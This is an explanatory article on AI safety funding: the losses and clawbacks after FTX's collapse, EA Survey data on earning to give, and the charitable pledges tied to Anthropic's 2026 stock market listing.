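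The people who ran the Future Fund resigned as FTX collapsed. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the fund. They expected the fund to break many of its promises to grantees.

### How much money did AI safety lose?

FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations, according to a New York Times report summarised in *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*. This figure overstates the loss to safety research because it includes $500 million of Anthropic shares. *Why Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* (Kahn, 2022) reported that FTX had led a $580 million investment round in Anthropic. The shares became an asset that the bankruptcy estate could sell.

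That leaves about $30 million for the other organisations, or roughly $430,000 each. It was also a small part of FTX's philanthropy. The FTX Foundation and related nonprofits put their donations to all causes at $190 million, according to Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022).

The bigger loss was the money that AI safety groups had expected in later years. At the pace of its first four months, the Future Fund would have spent about $60 million a year on AI, more than the $46 million that Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2023. To replace that $60 million, the field would have needed 400 more people like the trader in the earlier example, each giving $150,000 a year.

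### Who had to give money back?

Korbinian Kettnaker had just begun a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge when FTX failed. The Future Fund had approved a grant of $158,000 for his fees and living costs but hadn't paid it yet. His college gave him until 31 January 2023 to find other funding, and he left the next day. Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023) counted at least 20 researchers at leading universities with grants of more than $100,000 each.

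Grantees who had already been paid worried about losing the money. Under US bankruptcy law, a court can order people to return payments they received in the 90 days before a bankruptcy filing. In February 2023, FTX asked recipients of its money to send it back by the end of the month and said it might sue those who didn't. A bankruptcy lawyer told Reuters that about a dozen Future Fund grantees had been in touch, with grants of $100,000 to $2 million.

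Some organisations felt they should return the money whatever the law required. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit, had received $1.25 million. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and set it aside. ARC called the decision straightforward because it hadn't spent most of the grant and other supporters were willing to replace the money, but a researcher who had already spent a year's stipend on rent couldn't do the same.

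Effective Ventures, then the legal home of 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can and the Centre for Effective Altruism, repaid $26.8 million, which was everything it had received from FTX in 2022, according to its *EV updates*. BERI, a nonprofit that supports university research groups, also returned all its FTX money.

Other cases were less amicable. The estate looked into recovering $6.5 million from the Center for AI Safety, according to GZERO Media's *Hard Numbers*. It also demanded $5 million from Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley, according to Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue*. Lightcone replied that it had received about $4 million and had spent nearly all of it before the collapse.

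By spring 2024, the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, or around $1.4 million each. Its lawyers concluded that the smallest of the over 1,200 donations on their list probably weren't worth pursuing. But Open Philanthropy's in-house legal team, which described these findings in *FTX Examiner Report*, knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received demand letters.

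The deadline for new claims under US bankruptcy law passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. One grant recipient in New Zealand thought local law might allow claims for six years, but that probably nobody would pursue a small grant. Another had left the money unspent and now gave all of it to global poverty charities. So even recipients the FTX estate never sued could spend two years unsure whether they could use their grants.

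### What happened to people who had changed jobs?

In the trader example, FTX's fortune had raised the indifference amount to $156,000, just above the trader's donation. Without FTX, that amount falls back to $100,000. In theory, a trader who took the job should now return to trading.

It's hard to go back. The trading firm may have filled the post, and the nonprofit has already spent time training its new researcher. People who had switched careers on a short Future Fund grant were worse off, because they had no permanent job in their new field. A large donor can disappear within a week, so the funding available in a given year is a poor reason on its own to leave a career that would be hard to re-enter.

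Many of these people turned to Open Philanthropy, which had paused most new grants for AI, biosecurity and effective altruist movement building while it decided how much to raise its funding bar. Karnofsky (2023) explained how it set the new bar in *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*. Staff ranked nearly all the grants they had made in these areas over the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX-associated funders. They then divided the ranking into tiers and calculated the cost of funding everything down to each tier.

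About 40 per cent of the money Open Philanthropy had granted would easily have met the new standard. Another 30 per cent would have met it only under certain conditions, such as the grant taking little time to investigate. Karnofsky gave 55 per cent as a reasonable single estimate of the share that would have passed, and said the rest had not been bad grants. He expected to end funding for more projects than usual, but to give them enough notice to plan.

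Karnofsky expected Open Philanthropy's total spending in these areas to stay flat or rise. Its bar for funding still went up because FTX's grantees now needed other funders, the field was growing, and a fall in Meta's share price had reduced Open Philanthropy's capital. Job seekers therefore faced more competition for a similar amount of money.

The new bar also depended on how fast Open Philanthropy wanted to spend. Karnofsky calculated that, with a 5 per cent return after inflation, spending about 8 per cent of the initial capital each year would use it up in 20 years, while spending 5.5 per cent would make it last 50. Open Philanthropy could roughly double its spending before reaching the 20-year pace, which implies that it was spending about 4 per cent. Someone who expected dangerous AI within a decade could reasonably argue that it should spend faster and keep the bar lower. Karnofsky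 expected the number of good projects to grow faster than the money over the next few years, so he wanted to leave room for spending to grow.

Open Philanthropy didn't publish the ranking. In the comments, someone who worked at a charity incubator said potential founders were put off because they didn't know what Open Philanthropy would support, and that other donors could have used the ranking to find gaps. Staff at Rethink Priorities and Lightcone offered to make their own rankings public. Other commenters feared that readers would mistake a judgement about one grant for a judgement about a whole organisation.

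### Why was it risky to rely on so few donors?

Before the collapse, Moskovitz, Tuna and the FTX founders held about 85 per cent of the money committed to effective altruist causes. Having two large fortunes rather than one gave limited protection, because both depended heavily on technology or cryptocurrency investments. Prices fell in both markets during 2022, so Open Philanthropy had less capital just as FTX's grantees sought help.

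Donors whose wealth is tied up in one company, as the FTX founders' was, can't easily diversify. It's often easier for a field to find more donors, and people who earn salaries in different industries are unlikely to all lose their incomes at once. This makes their donations more valuable than the amounts alone suggest, though these donors would still struggle to replace a fund spending $60 million a year.

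The collapse also exposed the risks of putting many organisations inside one legal entity. After settling with FTX's estate, Effective Ventures announced that 80,000 Hours and its other projects would become independent. It thought the old structure had made new projects easier to start, but that separate organisations would make the movement more resilient.

### Does the case discredit earning to give?

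After the collapse, critics asked whether Bankman-Fried had used effective altruist ideas to justify fraud as well as his choice of career. MacAskill replied on Twitter that anyone who had deceived customers had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". He cited passages in which he and Toby Ord had warned against doing harm for the greater good. Kahn pointed out that these warnings rested partly on the damage bad publicity would do to the cause, a reason that won't deter someone who doesn't expect to be caught.

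Earning to give doesn't require stealing, and most people who do it donate part of a salary. Kaufman, for example, wrote software for Google and never controlled customers' deposits. Many people also commit fraud with no intention of giving the money away, so one conviction can't show that donors are more likely to commit fraud.

But the idea can encourage recklessness when the sums are very large. People who earn money for themselves have a reason to stop gambling once they are rich, because another billion dollars would hardly change their lives. Someone who plans to donate everything, and who thinks every dollar does the same amount of good, has no such reason.

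Suppose a donor with $10 billion can repeatedly bet all of it, with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the money and a 49 per cent chance of losing it. Each bet raises the expected donation by 2 per cent. After ten bets, the expected donation is about $12.2 billion, but there is only a 1 in 840 chance that any money is left. A donor who keeps betting for this reason wrongly assumes that every dollar does equal good. The second $10 billion would achieve less than the first, and a sudden loss would hurt everyone who had planned around the money. If the donor is betting with customers' deposits, most of the harm falls on people who never agreed to take the risk.

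Bankman-Fried liked enormous risks. In the comments on the resignation post, a former Alameda employee recalled him saying publicly that he had bet the whole company on FTX, despite giving it less than a 20 per cent chance of success. Another former employee, who had clashed badly with him years earlier, thought his disregard for legal safeguards mattered more than his appetite for risk. This employee said he believed that rules didn't apply to him and that the ends justified the means. The employee didn't blame effective altruism for his character.

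If the second employee is right, someone who was already dishonest got a good reputation from earning to give. That still counts against the idea, because the reputation may have made customers and grantees less suspicious.

Nobody can be sure what Sam Bankman-Fried was thinking, but the case gives no reason for someone at a law-abiding trading firm to stop donating. It does count against plans to make billions with other people's money and little oversight. An attitude that treats ordinary moral rules as obstacles to a larger donation also deserves blame, because it makes fraud easier to excuse.

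### What did 80,000 Hours change?

80,000 Hours revised its website in May 2023 and explained the changes in a post. The charity regretted having featured Bankman-Fried as a positive example, and thought it plausible that his embrace of "naive maximising" had contributed to FTX's collapse. The phrase means pursuing whatever seems to do the most good without enough regard for other values or for the chance of being wrong. It made these changes:

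- **Earning to give:** It added Bankman-Fried as a negative example and wrote more about the risks of doing harm or becoming corrupt. It became more sceptical of very ambitious earning to give, but didn't rule it out.
- **Influence:** It stressed that people with a lot of money or power need good governance and should be accountable to others.
- **Risk:** It advised readers to limit the possible downsides, for themselves and the world, before pursuing large gains.
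- **Moral limits:** It put more emphasis on good character and on respecting a range of values. It warned against acts that seem very wrong by common sense, even for a supposed greater good.
- **Accidental harm:** It added much more advice on how to avoid making things worse by mistake.
- **Language:** It wrote more often about doing "more good" and less about doing "the most good".
- **Effective altruism:** It slightly reduced its emphasis on getting involved in the movement.
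- **New articles:** It published a newsletter on character and a blog post on moderation.
- **Role models:** It began to vet the people it featured more carefully.
- **Founding new projects:** It took this off its list of priority careers and put it among options that are "high-impact but especially competitive".

Most of these changes were about how to behave in a career rather than which career to choose. The clearest exception was the change about founding projects. Less than two years earlier, Todd had named founders among the people the movement most needed. The charity now said that less money was available, and that another new project was probably worth less because so many people had already started one.

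Although money had become scarcer, none of the listed changes made earning to give a higher priority. 80,000 Hours said it stood by the vast majority of its advice.

### How did funding recover from 2023 to 2025?

Kahn feared the scandal would discourage talented students from entering AI safety. But OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after his article, and public interest in AI rose sharply. The AI safety field grew quickly, and by late 2024 Todd thought its funding hadn't kept up.

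AI safety lost one of its largest donors when FTX collapsed, and the field then relied mostly on Open Philanthropy. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. By the same estimates, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes mainly Jaan Tallinn's money, spent about $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants to individuals, spent roughly $4.3 million. Open Philanthropy therefore provided about 57 per cent of the three funds' total, even without counting the money it gave to the Long-Term Future Fund.

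Governments and companies also began to fund more work on AI risk. In April 2023, the UK government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models. That October, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a $10 million fund, mainly for better ways to test AI models. OpenAI offered another $10 million for technical research in December. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) planned to spend $20 million over 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy. Grants from the companies and the NSF went to technical work, so they did little to help think tanks or training programmes.

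Several new grantmakers appeared too, though some distributed money from existing donors. Lightspeed Grants planned to give away $5 million in its first round, but most of it came from Tallinn. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund specialised in small grants, often to individuals. Manifund chose people and gave them budgets to distribute, much as the Future Fund had done. The Navigation Fund, backed by the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, was a new source of money, and Todd had heard it was starting to make larger grants.

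Coefficient Giving donated $409 million to AI safety in 2025 by Manifund's count, almost nine times the estimate for 2023. The two figures come from sources that count differently, and single grants can cover several years, so the real growth may have been much smaller.

### Which gaps did Todd find?

In December 2024, Todd, in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, reported what he had learned while recommending grants for SFF. More than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, which had recently stopped supporting several kinds of work:

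- many Republican-leaning think tanks, such as the Foundation for American Innovation
- research on problems that would remain even if AI systems did what people intended, such as whether they can have feelings
- the "rationality" community, including LessWrong, Lightcone and MIRI
- outreach to high school students

Good Ventures gave other work no money, or less than Todd thought it should. Many think tanks outside the United States didn't want to seem influenced by an American funder. Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire staff to assess technical research, so it was probably underfunding that research too.

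Todd guessed that groups in these categories could draw on only about a quarter of the available philanthropic capital. SFF gave out more than $19 million, above its target of $5–15 million, but couldn't fill all the funding gaps.

| Organisation | SFF grant | What Todd reported |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, which works on biological risks, including those from AI | $250,000 | He would have been happy for it to get $1 million |
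| Center for AI Safety | $1.1 million | It could use more and received nothing from Open Philanthropy |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $1.6 million | It could use more for political work |
| Apollo Research | $250,000 | Its budget was in the millions |
| METR, which tests the abilities of AI models | Not stated | It had money for the short term, but its computing costs were rising fast |
| Lightcone | Not stated | It had a "major funding shortfall" |
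| Non-trivial, which runs programmes for high school students | Not stated | It had a $1 million gap |
| MATS | Not stated | It could pay for more fellows |

Todd estimated that groups Good Ventures didn't support faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the SFF round. If so, the trader's $150,000 would do as much good given to those groups as $225,000 to $450,000 given to the kinds of work Good Ventures still funded. At the top of that range, donating would be better than taking the research post even if nobody else could fill it, which raises the indifference amount to $350,000.

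But this assumes that the donor agrees with Todd and SFF about which groups deserve money. Someone who shares Good Ventures' doubts about those groups gains nothing from the higher bar. Todd said in 2022 that a twofold change in the bar shouldn't affect many career decisions, so a range of 1.5 to 3 is a weak reason to leave direct work. His 2024 advice was for people who already had money to give.

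He also saw a role for smaller donors in finding new organisations. Open Philanthropy could easily miss groups that needed less than $250,000, individuals who needed grants, and projects that needed money quickly. A donor could pay for the first year of a promising project and then recommend it to Open Philanthropy. This takes time and good judgement as well as money, so it may be hard to combine with a demanding job in finance.

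Todd expected other donors to cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years. MATS has grown since then, and in 2026 it was recruiting to double its staff. The rise in Coefficient Giving's total doesn't show whether the other gaps closed, because much of the shortfall was in work it had chosen not to fund. Political campaigns will still need individual donors however much foundations spend, because US law bars foundations from contributing to them.

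## How many effective altruists earn to give, and how much do they donate?

Most people who say they earn to give donate far less than the trader in the earlier examples, who gives away $150,000 a year. Their median donation in 2019 was $2,000, according to a survey researcher's comment in *Debate* (2025), an EA Forum discussion of whether enough people earn to give.

Between 10 and 38 per cent of effective altruists surveyed have said that they earn to give or plan to, depending on the year and the question.

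### Early counts

One early estimate comes from 80,000 Hours' *How much do people pursuing earning to give actually give?* (2014). The charity counted people only if they were involved in effective altruism, wanted a high-paying career, cared about how effective their donations were, and aimed to give away more than a tenth of their income. It read the career plans of 205 people who had answered its survey and judged that about 50 qualified. After adding others it knew about and guessing at the rest of the movement, it was confident that there were at least 100, or 5 to 10 per cent of active effective altruists.

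80,000 Hours identified 39 people whose plans it had changed and who were pursuing earning to give. It picked ten at random and asked how much they had donated in total over the previous three years. The median was £1,310, or about $700 a year, and the mean was £25,474. One person at a trading firm gave 77 per cent of the total, and without that person the mean was £6,430. Two of the ten were still students and another had only just started work.

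Whether a sample of ten happens to include a donor like that greatly changes the average. The charity also profiled Sam Bankman-Fried, then in his final year at MIT. He had not yet donated anything, but expected to be giving about $1 million a year within a few years.

The charity's estimate is similar to MacAskill's 2016 figure of 10 per cent for attendees at EA Global, the movement's main conference.

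### What has the EA Survey found?

Volunteers ran the first EA Survey in 2014, and Rethink Priorities runs it now. Hurford, Reese and colleagues found in *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* that 34 per cent of respondents who named a career aimed to earn to give. Rethink Priorities' *4 Donation* has figures for 2015 to 2020, and *EA Survey 2022* (Sleegers and Moss, 2023) covers the next edition. The latest edition listed in *Effective Altruism Survey*, the EA Forum's index of results, is from 2024.

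| Survey | Source | Respondents | Question | Earning to give | Non-students only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Hurford and colleagues | 813 | Career they were pursuing | 26% | – |
| 2015 | Rethink Priorities | 2,362 | Career plan | 22% | 32% |
| 2017 | Rethink Priorities | 1,845 | Career plan | 22% | 38% |
| 2018 | Rethink Priorities | 2,599 | "What broad career path are you planning to follow?" | 30% | 34% |
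| 2019 | Rethink Priorities | 2,509 | Best guess at the career path or paths they would follow | 28% | 26% |
| 2020 | Rethink Priorities | 2,056 | "Which of the following best describes your current career?" | 15% | 23% |
| 2022 | Sleegers and Moss | 3,567 | Main career strategy for having an impact | 10% | – |
| 2024 | *Debate* | 2,078 | Main career strategy for having an impact | 15% | – |

The percentages up to 2020 are of all respondents, including those who skipped the career question, so the 2014 row has 26 per cent instead of 34. The 2015 row is doubtful because the original report, which *EA donations* quotes, counted only 316 people planning to earn to give, which would be 13 per cent of the sample.

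### How much does the wording matter?

In the 2019 survey, the share of people who chose earning to give ranges from 15 to 38 per cent, depending on how it is calculated. People could choose as many career paths as they liked. According to the EA Forum report on the results, 709 of the 1,877 people who answered chose earning to give, which is 38 per cent. Dividing by everyone who took the survey gives the 28 per cent in the table. But 219 of the 709 also planned to work at an effective altruist organisation, and only 283, or 15 per cent of those who answered, chose earning to give alone.

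A year later, Rethink Priorities asked about people's current careers instead of their plans. The overall share fell from 28 to 15 per cent, but among non-students it fell only from 26 to 23 per cent. Among students and people who didn't say whether they were students, the figures imply a fall from about 35 to 7 per cent. Students can plan to earn to give but usually can't be doing it yet, so most of the apparent drop in 2020 came from the new question.

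The question changed again in 2022, when the researchers asked people for their main strategy for having an impact through their careers. A software engineer who donates part of their salary while building skills for a research job might have chosen earning to give in 2019 and something else in 2022. About a fifth of respondents in 2022 were still deciding. The researchers asked about careers in the same way only in 2022 and 2024, so those two surveys allow the best comparison over time.

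### Who answers the survey?

Anyone who identifies with effective altruism can fill in the survey, and nobody has a full list of effective altruists to compare the respondents with. In 2014 the organisers publicised it mainly through Facebook, the forum LessWrong and their own contacts. Non-students who found the survey through LessWrong had a median income of $50,000, compared with $29,400 for those from the main Facebook group and about $19,000 for the organisers' contacts. If more LessWrong readers take part, its respondents will probably include more people who can earn to give.

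To check for this kind of bias, Hurford and colleagues messaged 200 randomly chosen members of the Facebook group and offered them a chance to win $250 for taking part. Only 28 replied. Their answers didn't differ significantly from those of the group's other respondents, but a sample that small could hide large differences.

The survey also misses many committed donors. Rethink Priorities cites estimates that only about 20 per cent of Giving What We Can members and 40 per cent of highly engaged effective altruists complete it. Well-paid people may be too busy to take part, while people who give little may skip the questions about donations. These biases would push the average donation in opposite directions, and their size may change from year to year. Rethink Priorities' *2 Demographics* says it's hard to be confident even about changes between surveys.

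### How much do people who earn to give donate?

The figures below come from Hurford and colleagues for 2013, *EA donations* for 2014, *EA Survey 2017 Series* for 2015 and 2016, the 2018 survey for 2017, and *Debate* for 2019. The medians up to 2017 leave out students. The means for 2014 to 2016 are total donations divided by the number of people who planned to earn to give, including students.

| Year of donation | Median | Mean |
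|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $1,845 | $32,300 |
| 2014 | $783 | $8,600 |
| 2015 | $238 | $10,400 |
| 2016 | $799 | $14,000 |
| 2017 | $3,000 | – |
| 2019 | $2,000 | – |

The low medians for 2014 to 2016 are partly due to people who planned to earn to give but hadn't really started. The 2015 survey asked whether it was better to act now or to invest and do more later. Among non-students who planned to earn to give, the 112 who preferred to act now had a median donation of $1,933, and the 59 who preferred to wait had a median of $131. A reader quoted in *EA donations* pointed out that even $1,933 is only about 2 per cent of a $100,000 salary.

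In 2019 the median person earning to give donated 4.58 per cent of their income. Including students can't explain much of why this figure is so low, because non-students who earned to give in 2017 had a median income of $70,000 and a median donation of $3,000, around 4 per cent of that income.

About 30 per cent of the people who said they earned to give in 2019 donated at least a tenth of their income. Among all full-time workers in the same survey who earned over $10,000, 24 per cent gave that much, and the median donation was 2.9 per cent of income. So the typical person who says they earn to give is only slightly more generous than other effective altruists. Most give far less than the 20 to 50 per cent that 80,000 Hours describes as typical.

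If 15 per cent of respondents earned to give and 30 per cent of those gave a tenth or more, about 4.5 per cent of the sample did both. That is close to the bottom of the charity's early estimate of 5 to 10 per cent, which counted only people who aimed to give more than a tenth. The EA Survey's looser definition of earning to give may therefore explain much of the gap between that estimate and the survey's higher shares. Hurford and colleagues found only 84 people in the whole survey who gave a tenth, so their report that 106 people in 2014 earned at least $60,000 and gave a tenth of it must be a mistake.

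People who had been in the movement longer gave much more. Among those who joined between 2009 and 2014 and were earning to give, the median donation in 2019 was around $20,000, or about 20 per cent of income. Donors may give more as their careers advance, as Todd predicted in 2015, or people who stopped donating may have left the movement and stopped taking the survey. The result is weak evidence against David Brooks's worry that people in finance would lose their ideals, because anyone who did would probably be missing from the data.

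### How much comes from a few large donors?

In 2019, 1.3 per cent of donors gave 60 per cent of the money that survey respondents reported donating. Six people who each earned at least $1 million together gave 35 per cent. A respondent needed to give $89,560 to be in the top 1 per cent, so the trader would easily qualify. Donations were similarly concentrated in 2013, when one person gave $2 million of the $5.2 million total.

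Donations varied just as widely among people earning to give in 2019. About 13 per cent had donated nothing and 31 per cent had donated less than $500, while 21 per cent had donated $20,000 or more. They made up about 15 per cent of the people who named a career but gave nearly half the money. Staff at effective altruist nonprofits made up 8 per cent of the people and gave 12 per cent of the money. They donated while doing direct work, though they might have given more in better-paid jobs.

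For a charity's budget, the mean donation matters more than the median, because one large gift can make up for hundreds of small ones. But a person choosing a career needs a realistic forecast of their own donations. In the trader example, the research is worth about $500,000 a year. Somebody who would otherwise donate $2,000 a year should take the research job even if they were only 1 per cent better than the runner-up, because the difference would be worth $5,000. Many people never get such an offer, and for them a $2,000 donation doesn't come at the expense of direct work.

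### How much of the money goes to AI safety?

Only about a fifth of respondents to the 2020 survey said where they had donated, and the published totals include people in every kind of career. These respondents reported giving $1.7 million to global poverty, $645,000 to animal welfare, $418,000 to AI and the long-term future, and $331,000 to building the movement. The category for AI and the long-term future, which included only MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund, received about 14 per cent of the money given to the four causes.

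Rethink Priorities also roughly estimated that effective altruists other than billionaires together donate about $44 million a year. It started with the $10.7 million that survey respondents reported for 2019, then assumed that people who skipped the donation question gave half as much as those who answered, and that 30 per cent of the movement had taken the survey. The researchers warned against taking the estimate too seriously, and another calculation by a member of the team gave $78 million, with a range from $41 million to $140 million.

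If 14 per cent of the $44 million went to AI and the long-term future, those causes received around $6 million a year. Open Philanthropy granted $63 million for AI risk in 2019 and $16 million in 2020. Smaller donors were therefore probably a minor source of money for the field, although $6 million was enough to support many small projects that a large funder might miss.

### Are the most involved people less likely to earn to give?

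In 2022, 5.7 per cent of highly engaged effective altruists said earning to give was their main career strategy, compared with 15.7 per cent of less engaged ones. Highly engaged people were much more likely to choose research. These differences may help explain why MacAskill found that so few people at EA Global planned to earn to give, since conference attendees are probably more engaged than average.

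But the engagement scale exaggerates the contrast. People rated themselves from 1 to 5, and the description of the highest level gave working at an effective altruist organisation as an example. Someone who leaves a bank for such an organisation may therefore become "highly engaged" just by changing jobs, while a banker who donates half their salary may choose a lower number.

The 2024 survey also asked about people's main approach to doing good, and 26.5 per cent chose effective giving. Only 15 per cent named earning to give as their career strategy. Many people therefore put donations first but didn't choose their careers for that reason. The opening post of *Debate* pointed out that even some of the 15 per cent may have pledged a tenth of their income but aren't trying to earn more.

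### Did the share change when the advice changed?

80,000 Hours announced its new advice in July 2015, and the next EA Survey began that November, according to the EA Forum. Among non-students, the share earning to give or planning to was 32 per cent in that survey, 38 per cent in 2017, 34 per cent in 2018, 26 per cent in 2019 and 23 per cent in 2020. Sleegers and Moss regard the 2017 data as a strange outlier.

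So the share didn't clearly fall until about four years after the announcement. A delay is plausible, because people need time to retrain and find new jobs. However, the wording changed in both years when the share fell. Letting people choose several careers should have raised the share in 2019, which makes that fall harder to dismiss. But the number of options rose from four to nine, so people who had settled for earning to give could pick something that suited them better.

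Between 2022 and 2024, the share rose from 10.2 to 15 per cent on the same question. The published breakdowns imply that about 55 per cent of respondents were highly engaged in both years, so a change in engagement doesn't explain the rise. Fewer people were still deciding in 2024, but the share still rises, from about 13 to 17 per cent, when they are left out.

The share rose even though the number of respondents earning to give fell, from roughly 365 to 310. The total number of respondents fell faster, by 42 per cent, from 3,567 to 2,078. The respondents in 2024 were also nearly two years older on average and more likely to have jobs. Some students may have graduated into well-paid work, and some people in direct work may have left the movement or ignored the survey.

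FTX collapsed shortly after the 2022 survey opened, leaving less money for direct jobs and a greater need for donors. Either change could have led people to earn to give, even if career advice had not changed.

Following the same people from one survey to the next would be a better test. Rethink Priorities can do this for respondents who log in or provide the same email address, but it couldn't match about three-quarters of the 2022 respondents to a response in 2024. Even matching everyone would show only who changed careers, so researchers would also need to ask why. Some people, such as the lawyer Michael Page, credited the advice for their move to direct work, but the surveys can't show how many others it persuaded.

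## How much AI company wealth could be given away?

The seven co-founders of Anthropic have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity. At the price investors paid in the company's stock market listing on 19 November 2026, the promised share was worth $112 billion, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). That is about 2,500 times the $44 million that all the effective altruists who aren't billionaires together give each year, by Rethink Priorities' rough estimate.

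However, the promised money may not reach AI safety soon, or at all. The founders can change their minds, many staff can't yet sell most of their shares, and none of these donors has to give to AI safety.

### What is Anthropic worth?

Pollard says Anthropic debuted at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. That fits the first public trade, at $111.50 a share, but investors in the offering paid $83. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts the number of shares at about 13.4 billion, so the company was worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price. The $112 billion figure for the founders' pledge also uses the offer price. At the opening price, it would have been about $150 billion.

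The shares soon fell, closing at $88.30 on the second day and at $81.91 on 24 November, after touching $75.61 that day, according to Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026). On 4 December they rose 11 per cent to $91.88 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*, 2026). At that price, the pledge is worth about $124 billion. The one-day rise added around $12 billion to it, or 30 times what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in all of 2025.

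### What have the founders promised?

The value of the founders' pledge roughly tripled during 2026, although no one promised a larger share. In March, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the pledge at $37.8 billion, assuming each founder owned about 1.8 per cent of the company. By late October, it was worth nearly $80 billion at the latest private share price, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). The listing raised it to $112 billion, or $16 billion for each founder.

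Anthropic's filing for the listing describes the founders' pledge as voluntary and revocable. A founder could keep the money, or wait 40 years before giving it away, without breaking a contract. The founders also hadn't specified when or where the money would go, according to *Anthropic's Seven Cofounders Pledge 80% of Equity* (2026), a local Focal News report published after the listing.

Anthropic's founders already have some cash. Each sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering for $280 million, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Together they received nearly $2 billion before tax for about 1.4 per cent of their shares. They could give away 80 per cent of that, or about $1.6 billion, without selling another share. That would be almost four times Coefficient Giving's AI safety donations in 2025.

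### How does the employee match work?

Anthropic adds shares of its own when employees donate theirs. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that roughly half of all employees take part in donation matching and that early hires could get a match of three to one. At that rate, if an early hire donates shares worth $1 million, the company adds $3 million.

Not everyone gets these terms. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes a match of "up to 3-to-1", and Olson links the top rate to early hires, so newer staff presumably get less. At one to one, the same $1 million gift would produce only $2 million. Anthropic now has 5,300 employees, so applying the 3-to-1 rate to all of them will give too high an estimate. But early hires tend to own the most shares, so the top rate may still apply to much of the money.

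The company pays the match in Class N shares, which have no voting rights. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the listing, they otherwise have the same rights as the Class A shares that the public can buy. They generally convert to Class A shares when the holder sells them to an outsider, so a charity should be able to raise as much cash from them as from ordinary shares.

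Staff can also donate through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. The donor can take the tax deduction immediately and can't get the money back, but US law sets no deadline for granting it to other charities. So shares in such an account are legally committed to charity, even if no working nonprofit has received anything.

### When can staff sell or give their shares?

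A lock-up is a period after a stock market listing when insiders may not sell or transfer their shares. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to Pollard.

The lock-up ends in stages. MarketWatch reports that up to 315 million shares became sellable on the first trading day, worth about $26 billion at the offer price. They belonged to current and former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders. The next releases are:

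- up to 303 million shares on 15 December
- up to 303 million on 5 January
- up to 353 million on 19 January
- up to 353 million on 2 February
- about 1.7 billion shortly after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026

More shares are released after each later set of results. These include Class N shares, most of which belong to business partners, so the schedule doesn't show how much staff will be able to donate.

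Anthropic had already let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026. Transformer reported that buyers were struggling to find willing sellers, apparently because many staff expected the company to become much more valuable. Donors who expect this have a reason to keep their shares even after the lock-up ends.

The founders' pledge covers about 1.35 billion shares, more than the 1.13 billion that investors bought in the offering. If charities sold that many within a few months, they would probably push the price down. Selling them evenly over ten years would mean 135 million shares a year. Investors traded 857 million on the first day, so the market could absorb gradual sales fairly easily.

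### Who would control the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund?

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a fund that would hold 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $55 billion at the offer price. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board could add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. After the first rise, the fund could own 7 per cent of a company worth 50 per cent more, which would slightly more than double the value of its stake.

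The plan required stockholders' approval. Three days after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not yet disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money. The fund would be a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, which chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving. This form also leaves Anthropic in control of the fund, which, unlike a charity, would have no legal duty to use its assets only for charitable purposes.

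AI safety nonprofits may not get much from the fund. Anthropic treats safety research as part of its business and does it in-house. Its main example of how the fund might be used is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. It has also ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, so campaigns for AI regulation can't expect money from those shares.

Anthropic says that earlier pledges and the fund would together commit roughly 20 per cent of its shares to public benefit. The founders' pledge accounts for about 10 per cent and the fund for 5 per cent. The remaining 5 per cent or so, which would be worth around $55 billion at the offer price, is presumably mostly staff donations and the company's match.

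### Which shares do nonprofits already own?

The largest charitable holding is the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's 26 per cent stake in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. The foundation can also appoint OpenAI's board. It already owns its shares, so it doesn't have to rely on anyone keeping a promise to donate them. But OpenAI hasn't yet listed on a stock market, so the foundation may find it hard to turn the shares into grants quickly.

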